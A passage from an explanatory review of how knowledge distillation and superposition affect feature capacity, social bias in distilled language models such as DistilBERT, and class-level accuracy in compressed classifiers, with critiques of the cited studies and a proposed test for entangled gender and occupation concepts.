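They assume that the student keeps the most important features up to this limit and permanently drops the others. The student's loss then cannot fall below the combined importance of the dropped features, however long it trains.

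To estimate these numbers for a real teacher, they trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024. In its twelfth layer they counted 28,665 features, of which 218 were active at a time on average. That makes α about 0.992 and g(α) about 26.9, so the critical width, the smallest that can hold every feature, is 28,665 / 26.9, or about 1,065. Two other layers had critical widths of 1,147 and 1,186.

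They then distilled the model into five students, all with the teacher's 24 layers, by matching its output probabilities at T = 2. The narrower the student, the higher the KL divergence at which it levelled off. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

| Student width | Parameters | Features it can hold, by the formula | Final loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 |
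| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 |

According to the formula, the narrowest student has lost 88% of the teacher's features. Sarkar and Deka used linear probes to test for six concepts: whether a text is a question, is in French, contains code, or is about sport, law or medicine. All six were still readable at width 128, and accuracy differed from the teacher's by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The largest drop was for sport, from 96.5% to 94.1%, while accuracy for code rose from 84.0% to 86.9%. They suggest that each broad concept rests on hundreds of fine-grained features, enough of which survive, and that the student's loss is higher because thousands of minor features are missing.

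### Weaknesses of the theorem

Part of the measured loss does not come from the student's width, since a student as wide as its teacher still ended at 0.586 nats, 44% of the narrowest student's loss. Sarkar and Deka treat this as a constant baseline and attribute the rest to missing features. Much of the baseline may come from problems in training, which have kept other students from matching teachers of their own size. Sarkar and Deka's students trained on only about 490 million tokens, and training the narrowest one for a third longer lowered its loss by another 2.8%.

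With the baseline included, the feature-based prediction explains 99.3% of the variation in loss among the five students. But a power law in width, which uses no information about features, explains 99.8%. The power law has one more adjustable constant, and five data points are too few to choose between the two models. The results confirm that narrower students do worse, but they are weak evidence that lost features are the reason.

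The critical width is also less precise than it looks. Substituting k, the average number of active features, and F, the total number, turns it into

critical width = k · ln(F/k) = 218 × ln(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065

The mathematics comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its standard result is that a width proportional to k · log(F/k) is enough, but this doesn't fix the constant of proportionality. Sarkar and Deka in effect set the constant to 1. A constant of 2 would double the critical width, so the critical width may be close to the teacher's real width of 1,024 only by coincidence.

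That result also assumes a powerful decoder, which searches for the sparsest combination of features that fits the activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that reading features with linear probes requires much more width. The width needed to read every possible combination of k active features grows almost as fast as k², rather than in proportion to k, and adding a bias and an activation function to the probe barely helps. Each layer of a network reads the previous layer in much the same way, so a student may run short of usable space even when it is much wider than the earlier result requires.

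The paper is also inconsistent in places. The abstract gives the formula a median accuracy above 93% on toy networks, but the text reports "MAPE = 93.9%" (mean absolute percentage error), which read literally means the predictions were off by 94% on average. The text also calls the formula an upper bound that overestimates the real losses, although the theorem states a lower bound. Finally, the appendix gives g(0) as 1, meaning that each feature that is always active gets its own dimension, but the formula divides by zero there. This does not affect Pythia, whose features are very sparse.

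The comparison has two further gaps as evidence about entanglement. The teacher was itself in superposition, with far more features than dimensions, so a student could have inherited some of its overlap. Sarkar and Deka also didn't train any small models without a teacher. Their argument depends only on how many features fit into a given width, so it would apply equally to a small model trained on ordinary text. If it is right, it predicts that a model's size affects entanglement, but not whether learning from a teacher does.

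### Lost features or merged ones

In the theorem, the student completely omits any feature that does not fit, so that feature cannot interfere with the others. The student therefore represents fewer features than its teacher, with no entanglement between those that remain.

A rough estimate of interference assumes that all active features are equally strong, that their overlaps are typical for the width, and that interference is as likely to be positive as negative. At the teacher's width, with 217 other features active, the false signal in any one readout has a standard deviation of √(217/1,024), or 0.46 times the strength of a real feature. If the narrowest student kept all the features, the figure would be √(217/128), or 1.30, which is too high to read features reliably. If it kept only 3,446 of them, about 26 would be active at a time, and the figure would be √(25/128), or 0.44, about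 the same as the teacher's. Real features vary enormously in strength, so only the contrast between keeping all the features and dropping some is informative.

Other research supports both outcomes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network stores per neuron. Training image classifiers to withstand inputs designed to fool them increased the number of features they stored when the task was easy and they had capacity to spare, but reduced it when the task was hard or capacity was limited. Compressing small networks that carry out simple algorithms seemed to create no superposition, probably because their features are not sparse. Networks short of space can therefore store fewer features instead of packing them more tightly.

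*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a toy model of a teacher and student. The teacher handled 1,024 features separately. A student with 1,024 dimensions learned them one after another, starting with the most frequent. Narrower students mixed the features and learned them all in parallel, with no sign of the strict order of importance that Sarkar and Deka assume. But Chen and colleagues compressed the features with a random map that training could not change, so the student could not drop rare features to make room for the others.

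We can't tell from Sarkar and Deka's probes which of these happened in Pythia's students, because a probe can read a concept that the student doesn't store separately. In the two-feature example, the merged student stores a single number for both a and b. If a and b follow a normal distribution with r = 0.6, a probe that predicts from this number whether a is above average is right 85% of the time, and a probe for b is equally accurate. By the standard of the Pythia experiment, both concepts have survived, even though the student can't distinguish between them. The probes err only on inputs where one feature is above average and the other below, and on those inputs each probe is right half the time.

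A probe could therefore reveal merging if researchers scored it separately on cases that go against the usual correlation, such as medical texts in a different language from most medical texts. Sarkar and Deka report only overall accuracy. None of their six concepts is a social attribute, so the experiment provides no evidence about gender and occupation. Several of the six are also easy to recognize from individual words, which makes them a lenient test of what a narrow student has kept.

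### Overlap that reflects real structure

Several papers from 2026 argue that some overlap between features is useful, and that an interpretability researcher who removed it would lose information. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish incidental from structural interference. Interference is incidental when a network saves space by reusing the same dimensions for concepts that rarely come up together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference reflects a relationship between the concepts. The days of the week, for example, may share dimensions because they form a cycle, and the network can use their arrangement to represent which day follows which.

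An overlap between stored directions also does not always cause interference; it caused none in the hypothetical Network A. According to Garg and colleagues, reading out a feature cleanly mainly requires its probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. A larger overlap in the student than in the teacher is therefore a reason to test for causal entanglement, not evidence of it.

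*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes networks in which interference improves the reconstruction. Prieto and co-authors trained networks like Elhage's on Wikipedia text, with each of 10,000 common words as a feature. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so "December" raised the readout of "Christmas". This increase was usually correct because the two words tend to appear in the same passages. In a passage that mentioned all twelve months, the months' contributions to the "Christmas" readout cancelled out.

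Width affected how heavily the networks relied on such correlations. Words formed distinct clusters by meaning with 200 dimensions and weaker clusters with 800. Weight decay restored the clusters, because storing correlated features together takes smaller weights than giving each its own full-strength direction. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions arranged the features in that circle. Networks with 6 to 10 dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 dimensions every feature had its own. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that the correlated pairs in the earlier toy model became indistinguishable because its artificial data contained more independent patterns of variation than the network could hold. In real text, a few patterns account for much of the variation, so related words can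 overlap heavily and remain distinct.

If the same holds for distilled students, a narrower one should rely more on the associations in its training text. These associations will often help. In the two-feature example, the merged student makes no error when a = b = 1, but when a = 1 and b = −1, both readouts are 0 and the student has lost both facts about the input. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, noting that interference lines up less well with the signal on examples whose correlations differ from those in training. An association between "nurse" and "female" is structural by Ivanov's definition because it reflects a real pattern in text, but it fails when the nurse is male.

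Structural overlap can also entangle features causally, so that changing one changes another. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in two Llama models. The overlaps between the directions closely tracked the correlations in how people rated 360 words on the same scales. They then pushed the models' representations of words along one scale and found that the effect on another scale was larger when the two overlapped more. For instance, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" tends to make the model rate it as softer.

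The smaller model's scales overlapped more. Three dimensions captured over 45% of the variation among its 32 directions, compared with over 33% in the larger model. If the directions were all perpendicular, three dimensions would capture 9%. The smaller model has 3 billion parameters and a width of 3,072, and the larger has 70 billion and a width of 8,192, so the theory predicts more overlap in the smaller one. But Kozlowski and Boutyline took their measurements 30% of the way through the smaller model and 50% of the way through the larger one, which could also affect the result. Steering the larger model caused much weaker spillovers, but it also had much weaker effects on the intended scale. They attribute this to the larger model's general resistance to steering, not to greater independence among its concepts.

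## Testing language models for gender and other social associations

Studies that measure social bias in language models and their students come closest to testing whether distillation joins gender to occupation. Most concern BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, and its student DistilBERT. DistilBERT has 6 layers to BERT's 12 and 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. Both models are 768 dimensions wide, so width gives no reason to expect more overlap in DistilBERT. Researchers disagree about which model is more biased, and much of the disagreement comes from the tests used.

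### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It extends an older test for single words, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). A researcher puts words into bland sentences such as "This is a doctor" and records one vector per sentence. The test uses two sets of target sentences, X and Y, such as sentences with male and female words, and two sets of attribute sentences, A and B, such as sentences about careers and families. Each target sentence w gets a score based on cosine similarity:

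s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The result of the test is an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

If the sentence containing "he" has an average similarity of 0.60 to the career sentences and 0.55 to the family sentences, its s is 0.05. The table gives invented scores for a teacher and three possible students.

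| Model | he | man | she | woman | Gap between group means | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| Student with weaker associations | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 1.55 |
| Student with noisier vectors | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Student that treats words of the same gender alike | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.73 |

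Because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, it measures how cleanly the two groups separate rather than how far apart they are. The first student's associations are a tenth as strong as the teacher's, but its score is the same. The other two students have lost information in different ways, and one scores higher than the teacher while the other scores lower, although the average link between gender and career hasn't changed. A student that has lost information can therefore look either more or less biased than its teacher.

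SEAT also includes a significance test, which reassigns the target sentences to two groups at random and counts how often the resulting gap exceeds the real one. Real tests use many more sentences, but the four words here can be split in only six ways, so even the teacher's 1.55 could easily be chance.

May and colleagues found that their own test, SEAT, gave inconsistent results. In BERT, it showed a strong association of gender with mathematics versus art (p = 0.00001) but no significant association with science versus art (p = 0.14), although the two tests are nearly the same in meaning. Another model showed the reverse pattern. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none, and they cautioned against treating an average effect size as an absolute measure of bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) calls SEAT ineffective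 for BERT, partly because its results become erratic when the template sentences contain more context.

Even a reliable SEAT score would be evidence only of geometric entanglement, because it describes where sentence vectors lie. Overlapping directions need not affect a model's output, and in the hypothetical Network A they had no effect.

### More bias in distilled models

*Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases* (Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2021) reports three tests on publicly available models, including three teacher–student pairs. The teachers were two versions of BERT, one of which ignores capital letters, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text. The first test was WEAT. The second, sequence likelihood, compared the probabilities of sentences saying that a man or a woman feels angry, afraid, sad or happy. The third, pronoun ranking,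 compared the probabilities of male and female words as the subject of such a sentence, partly correcting for the model's overall tendency to favor one or the other.

The students almost always showed significant bias, often much more than their teachers. On sequence likelihood, for example, RoBERTa's gender scores were between 4.2 and 4.6, while those of its student, DistilRoBERTa, were about 12.6. Positive gender scores favour men. One exception was race, where DistilRoBERTa's bias score was about half of RoBERTa's. WEAT scores changed little after distillation. For career and family, the score for the version of BERT that ignores capitals rose from 1.47 to 1.64.

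The sequence-likelihood result is strong evidence of more bias but weak evidence that concepts merged. DistilRoBERTa scored 12.6 for anger, fear and joy and 12.4 for sadness, so it assigned higher likelihoods to sentences about men regardless of the emotion. If distillation had tied gender to particular emotions, the scores would have differed more between emotions.

Pronoun ranking shows this better because its scores do differ by emotion. The last column of the table is the score for anger minus the average score for fear, sadness and joy. A larger difference means the model associates anger more strongly with men, relative to the other emotions.

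| Model | Anger | Average of fear, sadness and joy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ignoring capitals | 5.3 | −2.5 | 7.8 |
| Its student | 2.8 | −5.0 | 7.8 |
| BERT, with capitals | 4.2 | −1.5 | 5.7 |
| Its student | 2.2 | −7.5 | 9.6 |
| RoBERTa | −1.0 | −4.7 | 3.7 |
| Its student | −2.5 | −8.3 | 5.9 |

In the first pair, distillation shifted every score towards women by about the same amount and left the link between gender and anger unchanged. In the other two pairs, the link grew stronger, which is consistent with a student that ties gender more closely to emotion. These figures are rough, because the published scores appear to be t-statistics, which depend on how much the sentences vary as well as on the size of the bias.

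Silva and colleagues also showed that a geometric score may reveal little about a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a commonsense task and added its WEAT scores to the training loss, which reduced the scores almost to zero. On pronoun ranking, the model's preference for men in angry sentences was 37.3, compared with 10.6 for a model fine-tuned without the WEAT term. On sequence likelihood, a significant bias towards men became a significant bias towards women. A student that passes WEAT could therefore be more biased than one that fails it.

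### Which part of distillation is to blame

In *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of the extra bias. They retrained DistilBERT on 30% of its original corpus of Wikipedia and books, which preserved 98.7% of its performance on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. When they varied the number of layers, models with fewer layers tended to have higher average SEAT scores, with a correlation of −0.82. They concluded that limited capacity makes gender bias worse.

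Ahn and colleagues then examined the three terms of DistilBERT's loss, which train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, predict missing words in the text, and align its final activations with the teacher's. With all three terms, the average SEAT score was 0.992. Removing the alignment term barely changed it (0.960), while removing the output-matching term lowered it to 0.670 and lowered the GLUE score from 76.7 to 75.2. They inferred that matching the teacher's outputs improves general language ability but worsens gender bias.

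The six tests behind the average tell a less consistent story.

| Test | Attributes | Gender shown by | All three terms | Without output matching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | Career and family | Names | 1.236 | 1.093 | −0.143 |
| C6b | Career and family | Gendered words | 0.499 | 0.292 | −0.207 |
| C7 | Mathematics and arts | Gendered words | 0.907 | 1.153 | +0.246 |
| C7b | Mathematics and arts | Names | 1.428 | 0.139 | −1.289 |
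| C8 | Science and arts | Gendered words | 0.534 | 0.852 | +0.318 |
| C8b | Science and arts | Names | 1.347 | 0.653 | −0.694 |
| Average | | | 0.992 | 0.697 | −0.295 |

The six scores in the second-last column average 0.697, not the published 0.670. More importantly, C7b alone accounts for 73% of the net fall. Without C7b, the averages are 0.905 and 0.809. When output matching was removed, the association between gender and academic subjects was weaker in sentences that used names but stronger in sentences that used words such as "she". If output matching had joined the two concepts, removing it should have weakened the association in both kinds of sentence.

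The model trained without the teacher's probabilities may never have learned which names belong to women, although the score on C6, which also uses names, hardly changed. The result could also be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report variation between training runs, and May and colleagues had already found that nearly equivalent tests could disagree.

The comparison also lacks two of the models needed to separate the effect of size from the effect of imitating a teacher. Ahn and colleagues' tables give no SEAT score for BERT, because the row labelled "Original Teacher" contains the ordinary student's numbers. The tables therefore don't test the paper's premise, taken from Silva and colleagues, that DistilBERT is more biased than BERT. The paper also has no small model trained without a teacher, since even the model without output matching has an alignment term that ties its activations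 to BERT's. The correlation with depth was measured across distilled students, so it could reflect the size effect, the teacher effect or both.

Some of the association may come from the teacher. When Ahn and colleagues used a teacher already treated for gender bias, the student's average fell from 0.992 to 0.836. Their own method, which blends paired gendered words during training, lowered it further.

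In *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) ran a broader experiment. For each of two tasks, they fine-tuned BERT three times from different random starts and distilled each teacher into students of many sizes. They measured bias with WEAT and SEAT, and also in the models' output on the tasks. In one test, the model must decide whether "A physician bought a car" implies or contradicts "A woman bought a car". The right answer is neither, and the test measures how often the model gives that answer over about 1.9 million pairs.

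Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers. On most tests bias peaked at 4 layers. Even smaller students were mostly less biased, but their accuracy dropped more steeply. A student may need a certain amount of knowledge to express a stereotype, so a single comparison could show the student to be more or less biased than its teacher, depending on the student's size.

The 12-layer students were as large as their teachers and about as accurate, so size cannot explain their extra bias. This suggests that learning from the teacher caused it, but the students' starting weights could also be responsible. In the main experiment, the students started from random weights and learned only from the task's data, while the teachers had already learned from BERT's large general corpus. When students instead started with layers copied from the teacher, the choice of layers had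 a large effect on both accuracy and bias.

Hessenthaler and colleagues also narrowed 4-layer students from 768 dimensions to 96. How bias changed with width depended on the measure and on the kind of bias, and scores varied widely even among the three teachers. If narrower students entangle social concepts more, as superposition predicts, bias should rise as width falls. The results neither confirm this prediction nor rule it out, because a bias score measures overlap only indirectly.

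### Less bias in distilled models

Several studies found the opposite. Delobelle and Berendt (2022), in *FairDistillation*, developed a method for making fairer students, but ordinary distillation had already lowered one of their main bias measures. That measure, the log probability bias score (LPBS), uses sentences such as "___ is a doctor":

LPBS = log [P(he | job) / P(he | job hidden)] − log [P(she | job) / P(she | job hidden)]

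Dividing by the probabilities with the job hidden removes the model's general preference for "he" or "she". The score then reflects the effect of the job, so it comes closer than SEAT to measuring a link between gender and occupation. For highly paid jobs, BERT scored 1.16 and DistilBERT scored −0.27, a weaker link in the opposite direction. If the logarithm is natural, naming the job multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.2 in BERT and by 0.76 in DistilBERT.

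A Dutch student model also lost its teacher's association between men and well-paid jobs, with the score falling from 1.13 to −0.45. But it kept most of the general preference for men, ranking "he" an average of 6.7 places above "she" among its predictions, compared with 7.5 for its teacher. The first BERT pair in Silva and colleagues' tests showed roughly the reverse, as the general preference changed while the association stayed the same. Delobelle and Berendt suggested that distillation might act as a regularizer, discouraging a model from fitting incidental correlations, but they did not test this.

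Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, distilled GPT-2 into students with 4 to 10 of its 12 layers. They tested for gender bias with WinoBias, which uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a farmer asking what "he" or "she" could do to help. The smaller the student, the more often it preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype. StereoSet, a broader test, showed no clear trend. Smaller students also produced less toxic text, but on one set of prompts they wrote about half as many words as GPT-2, so there was less text that could be toxic.

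Xu and Hu tested three sizes of DialoGPT, which was trained without a teacher, to check whether small size alone explained the lower bias. The smaller versions were no less biased than the larger ones, so they credited distillation. However, DialoGPT learned from different data, so it is a poor substitute for a small GPT-2 trained without a teacher. Xu and Hu also acknowledged that their students predicted text less well than GPT-2 and that this alone could have made them seem fairer. A model that could not follow the sentences would choose each pronoun half the time and get a perfect score.

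That problem is acute in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* (Gonçalves and Strubell, 2023). CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and the ideal score is 50%. For gender, BERT scored 57.25 and DistilBERT 51.15. DistilBERT also had an average SEAT score of 0.138, against BERT's 0.620. But StereoSet also tests whether a model prefers a meaningful word to an unrelated one, and on that test DistilBERT scored 53.87, barely better than guessing, while BERT scored 84.17.

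DistilBERT's low score seems to come from a fault in the test. *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness* (Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues, 2023) reports a combined StereoSet score of 69.52 for DistilBERT. The combined score by definition cannot exceed the score for preferring meaningful words, so DistilBERT must have scored at least 69.52 on that measure in their test. Its CrowS-Pairs score for gender was 56.87, almost the same as BERT's. The two papers report identical gender scores for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa, so the discrepancy probably comes from the copy of DistilBERT that Gonçalves and Strubell used, or from how they ran it. Gonçalves and Strubell's figures for DistilBERT are therefore weak evidence that distillation reduces bias.

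Their figures for DistilRoBERTa are more informative because it preferred meaningful words as reliably as RoBERTa did. The gender score fell from 60.15 for RoBERTa to 52.87 for DistilRoBERTa on CrowS-Pairs, and from 66.32 to 64.28 on StereoSet, while the average SEAT score rose from 0.940 to 0.999. Measured bias therefore fell substantially, fell slightly or rose slightly, depending on the test.

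Other comparisons are also inconsistent. Sharma, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models*, found that DistilBERT and two other newer models were generally less biased than BERT. Ramesh and colleagues found that distilled English models were mostly more biased after fine-tuning for practical tasks, but results in other languages varied. *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT* (2024), which examines components such as attention heads in both models, also describes the earlier literature as divided.

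### Lost knowledge that looks like fairness

Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DIFAIR*, offered an explanation for at least some of the reductions. Their benchmark has 1,522 sentences that don't indicate a person's gender and 984 that do, for example through an earlier mention of the same person. Each sentence is missing a gendered word. A good model should assign similar probabilities to male and female words in the neutral sentences, and a higher probability to words of the indicated gender in the others.

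For each sentence, the benchmark takes the gap between the probabilities of the most likely male word and the most likely female word. The average gap on gender-specific sentences is the gender-specific score. On neutral sentences, the score is 1 minus the average gap. Multiplied by 100, the results were:

| Model | Neutral sentences | Gender-specific sentences | Gendered word ranked first in gender-specific sentences |
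|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.91 | 58.02 | 79.98% |
| DistilBERT | 93.55 | 30.05 | 58.33% |

A test with only neutral sentences would rate DistilBERT as far fairer than BERT. But on the sentences where gender matters, DistilBERT lost 28 points, nearly half its score. DistilRoBERTa also lost more than 25 points relative to its teacher. The last column shows how often the model's first choice was a gendered word, whether right or wrong. This rate fell too, so Zakizadeh and colleagues suggested that the students had become worse at filling in blanks in general. If a student gives both "he" and "she" a low probability, the difference between the two must be small.

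An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a teacher completes a neutral sentence with "he" at a probability of 0.40 and "she" at 0.04, for a neutral score of 0.64. A student that gives the two words probabilities of 0.07 and 0.007 scores 0.94. These scores are close to the real ones for BERT and DistilBERT, even though both models in the example prefer "he" by ten to one.

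The same arithmetic makes it harder to conclude that DistilBERT encodes less information about gender. If a teacher gives the correct word a probability of 0.60 and the other word 0.02, its gender-specific score is 0.58. A student that gives them 0.31 and 0.01 scores only 0.30, even though it favors the correct word by about the same ratio. The formula also ignores which word is correct, so a strong preference for the wrong word scores as high as an equally strong preference for the right one. The benchmark shows that DistilBERT's probabilities for the two gendered words differ by less, which is consistent with a loss of information about gender but does not prove it.

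Lower confidence in gendered words may not fully explain why the average gap is smaller in DistilBERT than in BERT. The gap shrank by 48% on gender-specific sentences and by 82% on neutral ones. If DistilBERT had become less confident by the same factor everywhere, both gaps would have shrunk by the same percentage, so some of its neutrality could be real.

### A test that could separate the explanations

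A high SEAT score with a small p-value shows that a model's vectors for male and female sentences differ in their similarity to concepts such as career and family. A higher score in the student than in the teacher is a reason to look for a new entanglement. But the score could also rise because the student lost detail about individual words, and it could fall because the student's vectors became noisier. Tests based on sentence probabilities are closer to behaviour, but many of them don't separate an association between two concepts from a general preference for one gender or from poor language ability.

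A test needs to vary gender and occupation independently, in sentences that state both, to distinguish a student model that entangles the two from one that knows less about gender. One template could be "My brother is a nurse, and ___ works nights". Replacing "brother" with "sister" and "nurse" with "engineer", separately and together, gives four versions. For each version, the tester records the log-odds of "he", log(P(he)/P(she)). This depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it stays the same if a student gives both pronouns proportionally less probability.

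In the invented results below, the second column gives the effect of changing the stated gender and the third gives the effect of changing the job.

| Model | "Sister" to "brother" | "Nurse" to "engineer" | Wrong pronoun for the male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8.0 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Student that knows less about gender | 3.0 | 0.4 | 21% |
| Student that joins gender to occupation | 8.0 | 4.0 | 12% |

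Both students make more mistakes about male nurses than the teacher does, and the student that hasn't merged any concepts makes the most. Judging by error rates on people who defy the stereotype would therefore identify the wrong student as the one that merged concepts. The students can be told apart by measuring two effects separately, because lost knowledge shrinks the effect of stated gender, while a link between gender and occupation enlarges the effect of the job. The sentence already gives the person's gender, so the job adds no information about the pronoun, and the actual share of nurses who are women can't justify a large effect of the job.

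The tester should also run the comparison in reverse, by describing a person's work, leaving the job title blank and checking whether swapping "brother" for "sister" changes the title the model fills in. Both directions matter because, as in the earlier two-feature example, a student that had dropped one concept could look merged if the tester changed only the other. To attribute a difference to distillation, the tester would have to run the same sentences through a small model trained without a teacher, and train each model several times.

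Such a test would be especially useful on current student models. The models in these studies are mostly small by today's standards, with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, and nearly all of them predict missing words rather than hold conversations. Ramesh and colleagues noted that their own study left out generative models. Results from DistilBERT may not apply to students that have learned from a teacher's written answers, such as distilled reasoning models, or that have had further training to avoid stereotypes.

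A large job effect would show entanglement only in the behavioural sense. As with the bird classifiers, the student might still represent the two concepts separately and combine them only in its last layer, and a test of outputs cannot detect that separation.

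## Testing classifiers class by class and group by group

A classifier can fail completely on a few kinds of input and keep almost the same average accuracy. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes with about 50 test images each, so a network that stopped recognizing one class would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Researchers therefore also compare models class by class, or between groups such as men and women. These comparisons show where a student has got worse and, with the right controls, whether the teacher caused the decline, but they are weaker evidence that the student's concepts have merged.

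### Rare cases in pruned and quantized networks

Early studies of this kind examined two other ways to shrink a network: pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each class's accuracy changed more or less than the average.

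On ImageNet, pruning half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly relative to the average. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.6% and affected 637 classes in this way. Quantization affected fewer, between 58 and 144.

They also identified the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually gave different answers, about 10% of the test set at 90% pruning. Unpruned networks got only 40% of these right, compared with 77% overall. The 85 people who examined a sample judged that 59% of these images showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore occurred because pruned networks changed their answers on images with no single right answer.

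Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of pruning across groups of people in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The error rates below for the pruned networks are calculated from the relative increases they published.

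| Error | Unpruned | 95% pruned | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a non-blond man blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| Labels a non-blond woman blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Misses a blond man | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Misses a blond woman | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |

The paper emphasizes the contrast between the 50% and 6% increases, and links it to the fact that only 0.85% of the training images show blond men. But misses rose more for women, and the overall error rates for men and women rose by almost the same proportion.

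The pattern is also the opposite of what merged concepts would produce. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so a network that had merged gender with hair colour should have become less likely to label men blond. Instead, men became slightly more likely to be labelled blond relative to women, whether or not they were blond.

### Distillation and the hardest classes

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that distillation can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on the hardest classes. They compared each student with an identical network trained on labels alone, so the differences come from the teacher. Distilling a 34-layer network into another of the same design raised average accuracy on ImageNet by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. An 18-layer student of the same teacher gained 0.15 points on average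 and lost 3.6 on the ten worst classes.

Ten classes contain only about 500 test images, so a fall of 2.6 points amounts to 13 images. Still, accuracy on the worst classes fell in all six pairings of teacher and student, including three where the student was as large as the teacher, so the harm does not require a smaller student.

Whether distillation hurts the worst class depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, distillation improved even the worst class. The team then removed training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Distillation still raised average accuracy by 2.2 points, but it lowered accuracy on the worst class by 1.5 points. But the worst class improved in a similarly thinned version of the ten-class CIFAR-10, so rarity alone does not predict harm.

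To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the 100 classes into ten bins by the teacher's accuracy. In five bins, the teacher on average gave a wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher in those bins. When they reduced the teacher's weight in the loss for classes where it performed badly, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose from 0.9% to 4.2%, compared with 2.3% for a network trained without a teacher. This supports their explanation that students copy and amplify a teacher's confident mistakes.

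One of their experiments shows that such harm can occur without any merging of features. They distilled random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no activation space in which the directions of two features could overlap. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points after distillation, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

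### Counting the classes that distillation changes

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's *What's Left After Distillation?* (2024) is the most thorough class-by-class study of distillation. They trained a teacher, a distilled student and an identical student that had no teacher. These are three of the four models needed to separate the effects of size from those of imitation. The authors repeated each training run five times from different random starts and varied the distillation temperature.

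For each class, they divided its accuracy by the model's overall accuracy, so that a uniform decline would not count as a change. They then compared the five results from one kind of model with the five from another, using Welch's t-test:

t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(s_x²/5 + s_y²/5)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations across runs. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.84 and both standard deviations are 0.03, t is about 3.2 and p is about 0.01. They counted a class as changed if p was 0.05 or less.

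The table gives the number of changed classes out of ImageNet's 1,000. ViT-Base and TinyViT are image transformers, and the other pair are ResNets with 50 and 18 layers.

| Temperature | TinyViT student vs. its teacher | TinyViT student vs. TinyViT trained alone | ResNet student vs. its teacher | ResNet student vs. ResNet trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 397 | 83 | 314 | 77 |
| 5 | 206 | 215 | 218 | 190 |
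| 10 | 78 | 426 | 86 | 408 |
| 20 | 69 | 447 | 77 | 427 |
| 40 | 244 | 276 | 238 | 223 |

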